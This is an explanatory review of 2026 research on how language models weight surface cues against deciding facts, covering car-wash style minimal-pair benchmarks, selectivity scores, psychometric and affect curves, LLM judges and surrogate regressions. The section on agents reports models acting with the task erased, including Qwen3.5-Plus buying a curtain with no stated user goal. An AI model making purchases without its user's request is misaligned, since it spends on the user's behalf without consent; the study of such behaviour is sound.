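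Each change in the expected direction added a point, and each change the other way subtracted one. Over three tasks, totals could run from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored about 12, Llama-4 Maverick about 11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite under 1. The same model could adapt well in one task and badly in another. Qwen2.5 VL 32B, for example, scored the maximum of 5 on position and −2 on line length. A high total is weaker evidence of a flexible slope than it appears, because the scoring also gives a point for no change at all, so a model whose line never moved would get the maximum score.

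A model can answer accurately and still weight its evidence poorly, as GPT-5 Mini did in the distance task. Its error was about 1% of the error from a constant guess when it used a text description, and about 20% when it used a picture. With both available, the best weighted average would give the picture a weight of well under 1%, but GPT-5 Mini's answers followed the picture more than that. As with the car wash, a weak cue influenced the answer although the model had much better information.

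Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, also tested simple visual judgments. They asked models which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was angular or round. They then plotted the probability of one answer against the strength of the evidence for it, which psychologists call a *psychometric curve*. Qwen 2.5 7B's curves rose smoothly in all three tasks, but not all were centered on the point where the evidence favored neither answer. In the circle task, the model was equally likely to choose either circle when the lower one was about 6% wider.

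Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the decision score reflects noisy internal evidence. If it does, a wrong answer to an easy question should have a weak score, because the noise would have tipped the evidence only slightly toward the wrong answer. In the contrast task, as the evidence got stronger, Qwen's scores grew stronger for correct answers and weaker for wrong ones. The pattern held in nearly every combination of model and simple visual task, and also when two of the models compared city populations.

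Unlike the car wash question, these tasks ask about the cue itself. They therefore show that a graded score can track relevant evidence, but not that a model can ignore an irrelevant cue. When the car wash was 10 meters away, for example, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the wrong option on an easy question. For questions about objects in blurred scenes, the scores for wrong answers no longer weakened as the picture got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because nobody knows what evidence the model is combining there.

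The score also predicted when Qwen would withhold an answer. After the contrast task, the researchers told it to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with weak scores. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were correct, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld. The model ranked its answers by reliability quite well, but it made an intercept error by setting the threshold for answering far too high.

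### Curves that straighten

Most of these fits assume the general form of a curve and estimate its slope and level. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared several forms. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. For wins, the main formula was

v(x) = β·x^ρ

If ρ is 1, the rating rises in a straight line with the amount. If ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before.

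When each amount had its own prompt, the ratings of all nine chat models flattened sharply as the amounts grew, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37 for wins and losses. Most models also rated wins more intensely than equal losses. Marks and Vollberg also tested two models with their earlier ratings in the prompt, or with all the amounts presented together. They repeated the experiment with percentage changes in a stock price. The table shows the exponents for gains.

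| Model and task | One at a time | Earlier ratings in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambles | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 Nano, gambles | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, stocks | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 Nano, stocks | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

When each win appears alone, Kimi K2.5's fitted ratings are 18 for £1 and 29 for £10. When all the amounts appear together, the ratings are about 5 and 42. The two fitted curves still correlate at about 0.95 over the 20 amounts tested, close to the top of the range for the car-wash and coffee-shop curves. Two curves can therefore correlate highly even when they differ in shape as well as steepness.

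When models chose between a gamble and a sure amount instead of giving ratings, most of them largely followed the expected payoff, and the preference for gains over losses mostly disappeared. The models' own ratings did not reliably predict these choices better than the sums of money did.

### Curves bent by the scale or the prompt

A rating scale with an upper limit can flatten a curve on its own. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for a £1 win is already 48 out of 50, so we can infer little from its exponent of 0.03 about how it would rate larger wins on a scale without a limit. Kimi K2.5's ratings were well short of the limit, so the limit does not explain why its curve flattened.

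Presenting all the amounts together also required the model to return a numbered list, and this change in format might lead it to spread out its ratings. Keeping earlier ratings in view partly straightened the curves without changing the format. Marks and Vollberg also checked for ratings that simply repeated the amount in the prompt, which would give a perfectly straight line without any valuation. They found more than a negligible number only when GPT-5 Nano rated all the gambles together, and their conclusions held after they removed these ratings.

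*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested words such as "some", which often implies "not all", and ordered them by how readily they prompt such an inference. Slopes across the ordered words ranged from about zero to −2 or steeper, depending on the model and on whether the researchers read its probabilities directly or asked the model about the meaning.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 small open-weight models answer personality questionnaires under different personas. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols labeling the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For many items, such changes to the prompt explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

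*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B chose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the kind of text shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. In the product study, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov swapped the order of the options but always asked for "A" or "B", so some of the irregular slopes they found could still depend on that format.

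### How much of the fixed-curve claim remains

These results are hardest to reconcile with the claim that a feature has the same weight in every task. Sensitivity to danger varied between flying, triage and investing, and the effect of a sum of money depended on whether the model was rating it or making a choice.

The claim that context only moves the curve up or down fits part of the product data, where the changes in level were large and consistent. But the slope also changed, though irregularly, and some remarks moved the score most when the model was nearly indifferent.

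The evidence best fits the weakest claim, that context can raise, lower, stretch or flatten a curve without changing its general shape. Price, quality and believed danger each pushed answers in the same direction in every model and context tested. But the regressions for products and risk assumed the curve's shape, so they cannot confirm it. When Marks and Vollberg let the shape vary, it changed from sharply curved to almost straight. Both curves are straight lines with different slopes on logarithmic axes, so whether the shape counts as the same depends partly on the choice of scale.

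Price mattered in every purchase and danger in every risky decision, so a flat curve was never appropriate in these contexts. The results therefore don't show whether a model can ignore a cue when it stops being relevant.

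## Removing the fact that should decide the answer

A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question may have worked out that the car has to be there. Or it may favor driving for any errand involving cars, or favor whichever option seems more cautious. To separate these explanations, researchers remove the need for the car, as in the gift card case, and ask again. A model that answered "drive" because the car was needed should now switch to walking, while one with a fixed preference for driving will not.

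Two questions form a *minimal pair* if they differ by one small edit and that edit reverses the correct answer. Without the second question, a high score is hard to interpret. For example, every request in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues contains an impossibility. A model gets credit only for naming the problem, so it can't do well by refusing everything. But a model that objects to carrying water in a slotted spoon might also object to carrying it in a ladle, and its score would be the same.

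### Two kinds of error

In the revision of their paper, Li and colleagues score both questions together. Let p_A be how often a model gives the constraint's answer when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it gives that same answer after the constraint has gone. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always switches correctly. It is 0 for a model that always answers "drive" (1 − 1 = 0), always answers "walk", or chooses between them at random.

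*Over-activation* means giving the constraint's answer when nothing calls for it, and its rate is p_R. *Under-activation* means missing a constraint that does apply, and its rate is 1 − p_A. *Balanced accuracy* averages a model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Most tests of this kind report only p_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from p_A gives the amount by which such a test flatters a model:

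gap = p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2 = (over-activation − under-activation) / 2

On Li and colleagues' newer set of pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 has a p_A of 1.00, so a test that included only the questions with a constraint would have given it a perfect score. Its p_R is 0.18, which makes its selectivity 0.82, its balanced accuracy 0.91 and the gap 0.09.

The gap measures which kind of error a model makes more often, not how often it makes errors overall. A model that made each kind of error 40% of the time would have a gap of zero but a selectivity of only 0.2.

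Selectivity, S, is also a lower bound on the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. At most 1 − p_A of the pairs can fail on the first question and at most p_R on the second, so at least S of them must succeed on both. The true share can be higher, and it usually can't be calculated from the two separate accuracies alone.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show that a model's overall accuracy can stay about the same when puzzles are reworded, even if many of its individual results change. They rewrote ordering puzzles without changing the correct answer, for instance by turning "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini was right on 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of the rewrites, but in 32.9% of the pairs it got exactly one of the two right. The accuracies were close because nearly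 as many results changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### The first benchmark

Li and colleagues built their first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to find out whether the car-wash failure extends to other everyday decisions. It has 500 prompts, of which 142 contain a constraint and 141 are rewrites with the constraint removed. The rest vary the strength of the cue or how openly the prompt states the constraint, or serve as controls. The cues suggest that an option is near, quick, cheap or, from its name, suitable. There are five families of constraint:

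| Constraint | Example | Mean accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station does not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Each of the 14 models answered every prompt ten times. When a constraint applied, 84.2% of answers were right overall, so the failure on the car-wash question is not typical of everyday constraints. Presence constraints were much harder than the rest, and accuracy on them ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

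The rewrites are less useful than they appear because they change more than the deciding fact. In one original, the user needs a car washed before a road trip tomorrow, while in the rewrite the user is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The errand, the object and the occasion all change, so any of them could cause a different answer. Another rewrite in the first version replaces a 500-pound safe with a desk lamp, and either answer is acceptable according to its answer key.

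Li and colleagues later audited 100 of these pairs. The two versions in a pair differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and only 4% of the pairs met the standard the researchers then adopted, which requires a length difference of at most two words and a character similarity of at least 0.80.

### Building closer pairs

The replacement, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios in which a single edit changes one fact but not the goal or the options. In an invented example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to collect a parcel, and the edit changes the parcel's weight from "90 kilograms" to "90 grams". The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

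Li and colleagues had 22 trained annotators check the pairs. Five people rated each version of a scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five preferred the expected answer to each version. Two other annotators compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

Of 141 candidate scenarios, the researchers excluded 24 and dropped another 17 that failed the last round, by which time they had the 100 they needed. Some of the excluded scenarios relied on constraints that aren't reliably true. For instance, many jewelry stores do replace watch batteries, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. HOB's opening car-wash scenario, the best-known example, was among 15 that still failed after a rewrite, so it did not yield a pair on which raters agreed.

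### What the closer pairs revealed

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. They had to choose one of two options, so a simple program could read their answers without a judge.

| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
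| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | |

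Every model has a selectivity well above zero, so none of them simply prefers the cautious option. On most scenarios, most models changed their answer when the deciding fact changed, as the working definition of reasoning requires. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that constraints have little influence.

Every model also over-activates more often than it under-activates. The raters do too, but the difference is smaller. Their selectivity of 0.867 is probably too high, because the same ratings determined which scenarios were included. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher selectivity is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms people.

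Llama 4 Scout had a respectable p_A even though its answers depended little on the deciding fact. Judged by its most common answer to each question, it got both versions right in 41 scenarios and gave the same answer to both in 58. In the remaining scenario it switched the wrong way, which no other model did in any scenario.

Models still miss presence constraints more often than other kinds. Pooled over the ten models, p_A is 0.729 for presence and at least 0.923 for every other family. The 16 presence scenarios account for about two thirds of all missed constraints. When the presence constraint was removed, models gave the constraint's answer no more often than they did in other families, so the problem is specifically that they overlook the constraint. This comparison is exploratory because there are so few scenarios, but HOB's results were similar.

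Two further versions of each scenario help explain the misses. One states the constraint outright, and the other adds a clause of similar length and form without stating it. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while the other clause left it at about 81%. All ten models reached at least 95% when the prompt stated the constraint, so they can use it, and their misses when it is unstated come mainly from failing to infer it.

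Selectivity weights both errors equally, although their consequences often differ. Someone who walks to the car wash has wasted the trip, while someone who drives to collect a gift card has only used the car unnecessarily. For many users, a model that over-activates therefore gives more useful advice. It is still a worse example of reasoning, because its answer does not depend on the fact that should decide it.

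### Prompts that ask for the preconditions

If models miss constraints because they don't infer them, a prompt that tells them to list what the goal requires should help. The first version of the paper reported gains from such a prompt on HOB, and Li and colleagues took them as support for this explanation. When they later separated questions with a constraint from those without one, they found that Llama 4 Scout had improved only on those without one. The share of these that it got right all ten times rose from 28.4% to 58.2%, while the share for constraint questions fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both.

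The tests on CORE-100 were stricter. Li and colleagues specified 12 comparisons in advance, testing three prompts on each of four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps or resources. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

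Only one comparison passed the correction, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.041 when the prompt broke the goal into steps. GPT-5.4's selectivity fell by 0.044 with the list of conditions, which had appeared to help it on HOB, but that change did not pass the correction. Claude Opus 4.6 already caught every constraint, so a prompt could help it only by reducing over-activation, and none clearly did.

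A fourth prompt, outside the 12 comparisons, told models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 did much worse with this prompt, giving the constraint's answer 31 percentage points more often when the constraint was absent but no more often when it was present.

The small effects of the other prompts conflict with the results of *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, which used an earlier set of pairs. In that study, four such prompts increased errors on questions without the constraint by an average of 42 to 48 percentage points across ten models. In the 12 comparisons on CORE-100, the change in those errors ranged from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 4.9. The earlier study relied on a single language model to judge the answers, and a further experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this method can be very inaccurate.

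### A judge with the wrong constraint

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers, 120 from each version of the scenarios, and could check its grades against the choices a program had already extracted. The grading instructions described the scenario's constraint, even when the constraint had been removed from the question.

GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the other versions, but it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to the questions without the constraint. When its instructions left out the constraint, it agreed with the program on all 480 answers, so the errors came from the description of the constraint and not from any difficulty reading the answers. An experimenter who trusted the first verdicts would have found severe over-activation in models that had switched correctly.

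HOB's own judge, Qwen3-32B, did not have quite this problem, because its instructions included a note when the constraint had been removed. It was still least reliable on those questions, where two human annotators agreed with it 86.8% and 74.7% of the time. Their agreement across all 300 responses they regraded averaged 89.7%. The first version had reported almost perfect agreement between the judge and human graders.

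### How the first reading changes

The first version's main result was that no model exceeded 75% on HOB. A prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, and the score combined constraint questions with rewrites and controls. On the constraint questions alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.5% by the same standard.

Li and colleagues also noticed that 12 of the 14 models did worse once the constraint was removed, and inferred a conservative bias. The closer pairs support the direction of that bias. But HOB is a poor guide to its size because of the benchmark's rewrites and judging.

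Their reading of the two exceptions has not held up. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did better on the rewrites than on the originals, which the first version called consistent with genuine reasoning. By the gap formula, that pattern means only that a model misses constraints more often than it invents them. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to HOB imply a selectivity of about 0.58, lower than the 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had supposedly shown the bias. On CORE-100, GPT-OSS-120B leans toward over-activation, like all the other models. Its apparent under-activation, which *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* also reported, may therefore have depended on the particular questions or the scoring.

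### Agents that act without a task

The same idea applies to *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, because the user's task should decide what they do next. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx" in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, released in June and later revised to include GPT-5.6-Sol. They kept the record of earlier actions, the current observation and the available options, and told the models that they could ask the user a question instead of acting.

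The tests used a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a simulated online store (WebShop). Five models each gave ten responses in each of 400 situations. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the store. The three Qwen models acted in at least 88% of their responses in all three environments.

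Liu and colleagues then sorted the situations by whether the visible context suggested a next step. If an agent has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. If it has picked up the phone but gone nowhere yet, the context doesn't suggest where to go. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model acted.

| | Household: step suggested | Household: choice open | Laboratory: step suggested | Laboratory: choice open | Store: step suggested | Store: choice open |
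|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 1.8 | 100 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7 | 14.3 | 58.4 | 13.9 | 99.8 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3 | 58.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3 | 76.9 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

A suggested step was associated with more action in every comparison but one. But the researchers sorted existing situations rather than adding or removing the suggestion, so other differences between the situations could contribute to the difference in action.

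Acting in this test is also not always a mistake. Some actions only gather information or would serve almost any goal, and the history gives hints about what the user wanted, but buying something is harder to justify. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, then bought a grey curtain, citing its own earlier selection of grey ("otherwise why click it?"). In the store, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 actions, and a language model judge found that all 920 depended on those requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely mentioned the gap, but it returned only about 100 characters of analysis per response, so the omission is weak evidence that it did not detect the gap.

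A second experiment damaged the task description without erasing it, for example by leaving out which box a result belonged in, and let agents ask for clarification. The agents did not ask in 82.2% of episodes. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in the laboratory fell from 84.0% with the full description to 52.0% with the damaged one. In 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one, it had not asked for clarification.

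In the closest counterpart to a minimal pair, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with one that made the originally recorded action wrong. For example, if a page offers red and blue and the user now wants red, an agent that chooses blue again has not adjusted. Before fine-tuning, seven open-weight models repeated the old action in at most 10% of responses. After fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations, the rate rose in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, reaching 55% for Ministral-8B in the household environment. The low initial rates don't prove that the models chose well, because any other action or an unreadable response also counted as not repeating the old action. But the rate also rose between an early stage of training and the end in the same 20 combinations.

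Liu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations reward two strategies equally. A model can predict the recorded purchase by checking the product against the task, or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks. To favor the first, they added a penalty to training based on this ratio:

ρ = prediction loss with a similar but different task / prediction loss with the original task

The recorded response is the same in both cases, so a model that ignores the task predicts it equally well either way, and ρ is 1. If the model uses the task, the response should be harder to predict when the task no longer fits, which raises ρ. The penalty applies when ρ falls below its value before fine-tuning. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Replacement tasks chosen at random gave almost no benefit, possibly because the recorded response was already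 so implausible under an unrelated task that the model could learn little from the contrast.

### What a changed answer reveals about computation

When a single edit reverses a model's answer, the edited fact must have influenced it. But the answer shows only whether the decision score is above or below zero. For example, the invented model from the distance sweeps with a shift of −7 would have perfect selectivity at 100 meters, although it gives distance the same weight on both errands. A model could therefore do well on pairs by following a fixed curve that a constraint shifts far enough to reverse the answer. Ruling that out requires pairs at several strengths of the cue.

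Even a model that answers every version correctly may be using a simpler method than the task seems to require. The puzzles by Jiang and Zhai describe a line of up to 1,024 people through comparisons between neighbors, then ask about the two people at the ends, one of whom is Amy. A model can answer by following the whole chain or by finding the one comparison that mentions Amy, because if she is in front of her only neighbor, she is in front of everyone.

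Models with similar scores can also work differently inside. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered about 76% of the constraint questions correctly. The researchers then copied part of each model's internal activity from a run where the prompt stated the constraint into a run where it didn't. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

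## Predicting a model's answers from surface cues alone

A minimal pair tests whether one fact changes one answer. To study many answers at once, researchers fit a *surrogate model*, a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's answers from a few chosen features. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), for example, researchers prompted a language model with many simulated patients, fitted a regression to its predictions, and examined the coefficients for bias and error. A surrogate built only from surface cues would be strong evidence for the fixed-curve claim if it predicted nearly every answer, even where the cues mislead.

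### The lens model

The method comes from the psychology of judgment. Egon Brunswik compared judging to looking through a lens, because a person who cannot observe something directly, such as a stranger's intelligence, has to infer it from imperfect cues. His student Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinicians. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, this work led to *policy capturing*, in which researchers work out from a judge's decisions how much each cue counted. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

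J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + bₖCₖ

J is the judgment, the C's are the cues, and the b's are the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to the judge's decisions. When only two answers are possible, researchers use *logistic regression*, which replaces J with the log-odds of one answer. The formula then has the same form as the strongest version of the fixed-curve claim, except that its weights come from one task and may not hold in another.

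A second regression uses the same cues to predict the truth. Together the two regressions explain how accurate the judge is:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + N · √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth, and G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the judgments. N is the correlation between the two regressions' errors. If N is above zero, the judge may be using a cue that the researchers left out, or combining cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reviewed 259 human judgment tasks and found an average Rₛ of 0.80 and an average N of only 0.05.

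### Why a weighted sum fits so many judges

A good fit does not establish that the judge adds up weighted cues. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) claimed only that the formula described a relationship between the information and the judgment, and he left open what happened in between.

Even a rule that involves no adding can look like a sum. Suppose a model recommends walking only if the place is near and the user does not need the car there. Code each condition as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

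s = near + car not needed − 1.5

The sum is positive only when both conditions hold, so it reproduces every answer. But the need for the car gates the answer in the rule and only shifts the score in the sum. A surrogate could therefore predict this model's answers perfectly and still misrepresent how the model combines distance and the constraint.

Dawes points out in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that sums work especially well when researchers code every cue so that higher values point toward the same answer. The exact weights may matter little. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, while the admissions committee's own judgments correlated only 0.19. This example is about predicting outcomes,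 but it also suggests that good predictions are little evidence that the weights are right.

Individual weights can mislead when cues are correlated. In an example from Hoffman, a judge's ratings correlate 0.4 with one cue and zero with another, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. It would give the second cue the same weight even if the judge had never had access to it.

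Researchers can also miss a non-linear pattern because of the formula they choose. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzed clinicians' judgments of personality-test profiles, in which earlier researchers had found no non-linearity. Formulas that included the spread of scores within a profile fitted the judgments better than the plain sum.

### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a task with an obvious correct method, which is to recall two numbers and compare them. The models answered questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Besides river length, the questions covered building and mountain height, city and country population, stadium capacity, university enrollment, social media followers, pepper hotness and atomic number.

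The researchers put each pair in 12 prompts. They used three wordings to ask for the larger item and three to ask for the smaller, and tried each wording with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for the numbers themselves.

The models' choices often contradicted the numbers they gave. Ranking a pair by those numbers gave the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to choose, and the smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but chose correctly less often. The gap between ranking by numbers and choosing directly may be somewhat overstated, because when a reply contained several numbers the researchers kept the one closest to the truth.

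They then tested three surface cues: which name came first, which item was more popular (measured by page views), and which name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" than with words such as "shortest". These cues often point to the correct answer. The more popular item is the larger one in 68% of the country pairs and 61% of the river pairs, but in only 24% of the element pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more popular. A model that answered from knowledge of countries' populations would therefore seem to be following popularity.

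To separate knowledge from cues, Lehmann and colleagues recorded whether each of four features (popularity, order, word association and the model's own numbers) pointed to the correct answer. They then kept an equal number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations. In this balanced set, popularity points to the correct answer exactly half the time, whatever the other features indicate. Balancing makes the sample much smaller. For OLMo2-32B, 4,032 of 18,643 river questions remained, and only 96 of 4,704 country questions.

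They measured each feature's effect with a *risk ratio*:

RR = P(correct when the feature points to the right answer) / P(correct when it points to the wrong one)

For order, the ratio compares the model's preferred position with the other one. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Order was the strongest shortcut in every model, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in its preferred position. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for a model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models, but order mattered more than those numbers in most small and medium-sized models. Order has no bearing on which river is longer, so these small and medium-sized models fail the working test of reasoning on many of the questions.

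### Surface cues against the model's own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues next built a surrogate from surface cues alone, a logistic regression with two yes-or-no features (popularity and word association) and a constant that could capture a preference for the first or second name. They compared its predictions with those of a simple rule, that the language model picks the item implied by its own numbers.

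The surrogate predicted the smallest models' choices better than the rival did. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, although the surrogate stayed competitive. However, the surrogate's average accuracy was only 59% to 70%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison was also uneven because the researchers fitted the surrogate to each model's choices, which let it learn a preference for one position, while the rival had no fitted parameters. Adding the same constant for position to the rival would have been fairer, and might have shown that small models' choices depend on both their numbers and a strong position bias.

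Each answer falls into one of four cases based on the predictions. The rivers in the table below are real, but the predictions and answers are invented. The Bega River (256 km) is longer than the Mystic River (113 km), but "Mystic River" is more closely associated with words for length.

| | Choice | Model's numbers favor | Surrogate predicts | Model answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
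| Case 1 | Mystic or Bega | Bega | Mystic | Bega | Its numbers |
| Case 2 | Danube or Nile | Nile | Nile | Nile | Numbers or cues |
| Case 3 | Mystic or Bega | Bega | Mystic | Mystic | Surface cues |
| Case 4 | Danube or Nile | Nile | Nile | Danube | Neither |

Cases 1 and 3 are the most informative because in them the numbers and the cues conflict. Case 3 was more common in small models such as Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B, while Case 1 was more common in larger ones. Answers were usually right in Case 1 and usually wrong in Case 3. Case 4 was rare overall but more frequent in the smallest model. The explanations are only probable, because there are two possible answers and a model choosing at random would often agree with its numbers or with the surrogate.

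To learn more about Case 2, the researchers swapped the order of the two names and asked again. In almost every model, about 30% of the answers moved to Case 1 because the model kept its choice although the surrogate now predicted the other item. Many small and medium-sized models instead changed their answer when the order changed.

### Choosing a strategy or adding up evidence

Larger models were more likely to follow their numbers when the two numbers were far apart. The average gap (on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.79 standard deviations larger in Case 1 than in Case 3 for the 32-billion-parameter models, but only about 0.04 larger for the 1-billion-parameter models. Larger models also relied more on their numbers when those numbers were accurate and changed little with the wording of the question.

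Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between two strategies, comparing numbers and relying on surface cues. But a single weighted sum could produce much of the same pattern:

s = w₁ · (log a − log b) + w₂ · popularity + w₃ · order

Here a and b are the model's two numbers, and the other terms indicate which item the cues favor. A large gap between the numbers would outweigh the order of the names even if the weights never changed. The effect of accuracy is harder to explain with fixed weights, because it suggests that w₁ falls when the numbers are unreliable. This effect could also be a measurement problem, if the number a model gives in a separate prompt is not the one it uses to compare the items.

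The chains of thought contain examples of such mismatches. When asked for each height in a separate prompt, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 meters for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. In its chain of thought, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 meters, and correctly answered that Mount Davis is lower. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 meters. The model's answer is consistent with the heights in its chain of thought but contradicts those from the separate prompts.

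Letting the Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering raised their overall accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The share of answers that agreed with the numbers the models gave when asked separately rose by nearly the same amount. The effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the two larger models, but order remained decisive for Qwen3-1.7B. Agreement still fell short of 100%, because sometimes the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers, or argued from something other than the numbers. In one case, Qwen3-32B reasoned that the Krka must be longer than the Breg partly because the Krka has famous waterfalls.

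### The weights of a court and a bank

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted weights to models and to the organizations whose decisions the models were supposed to reproduce. They compared the two sets of weights by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (b_org · b_model) / (‖b_org‖ ‖b_model‖)

A value of 1 means the two give the cues the same relative importance, 0 means their weights are unrelated, and −1 means their weights are opposite.

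For 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, coded into 45 yes-or-no features, the similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with more similar weights also reached the court's verdict more often. For a German bank's credit decisions, based on 20 facts about each applicant, the similarity for five models was only −0.25 to +0.06, and their accuracy was close to chance, at 44% to 54%.

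The credit study contains some of the best evidence that a weighted sum can predict a model's answers. When one applicant the model rated a good risk was compared with one it rated a bad risk, the weighted sum gave the good risk the higher score 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. For a regression fitted to the bank's own decisions, the figure was about 78%. The models' decisions were therefore more predictable than the bank's, although they followed different weights.

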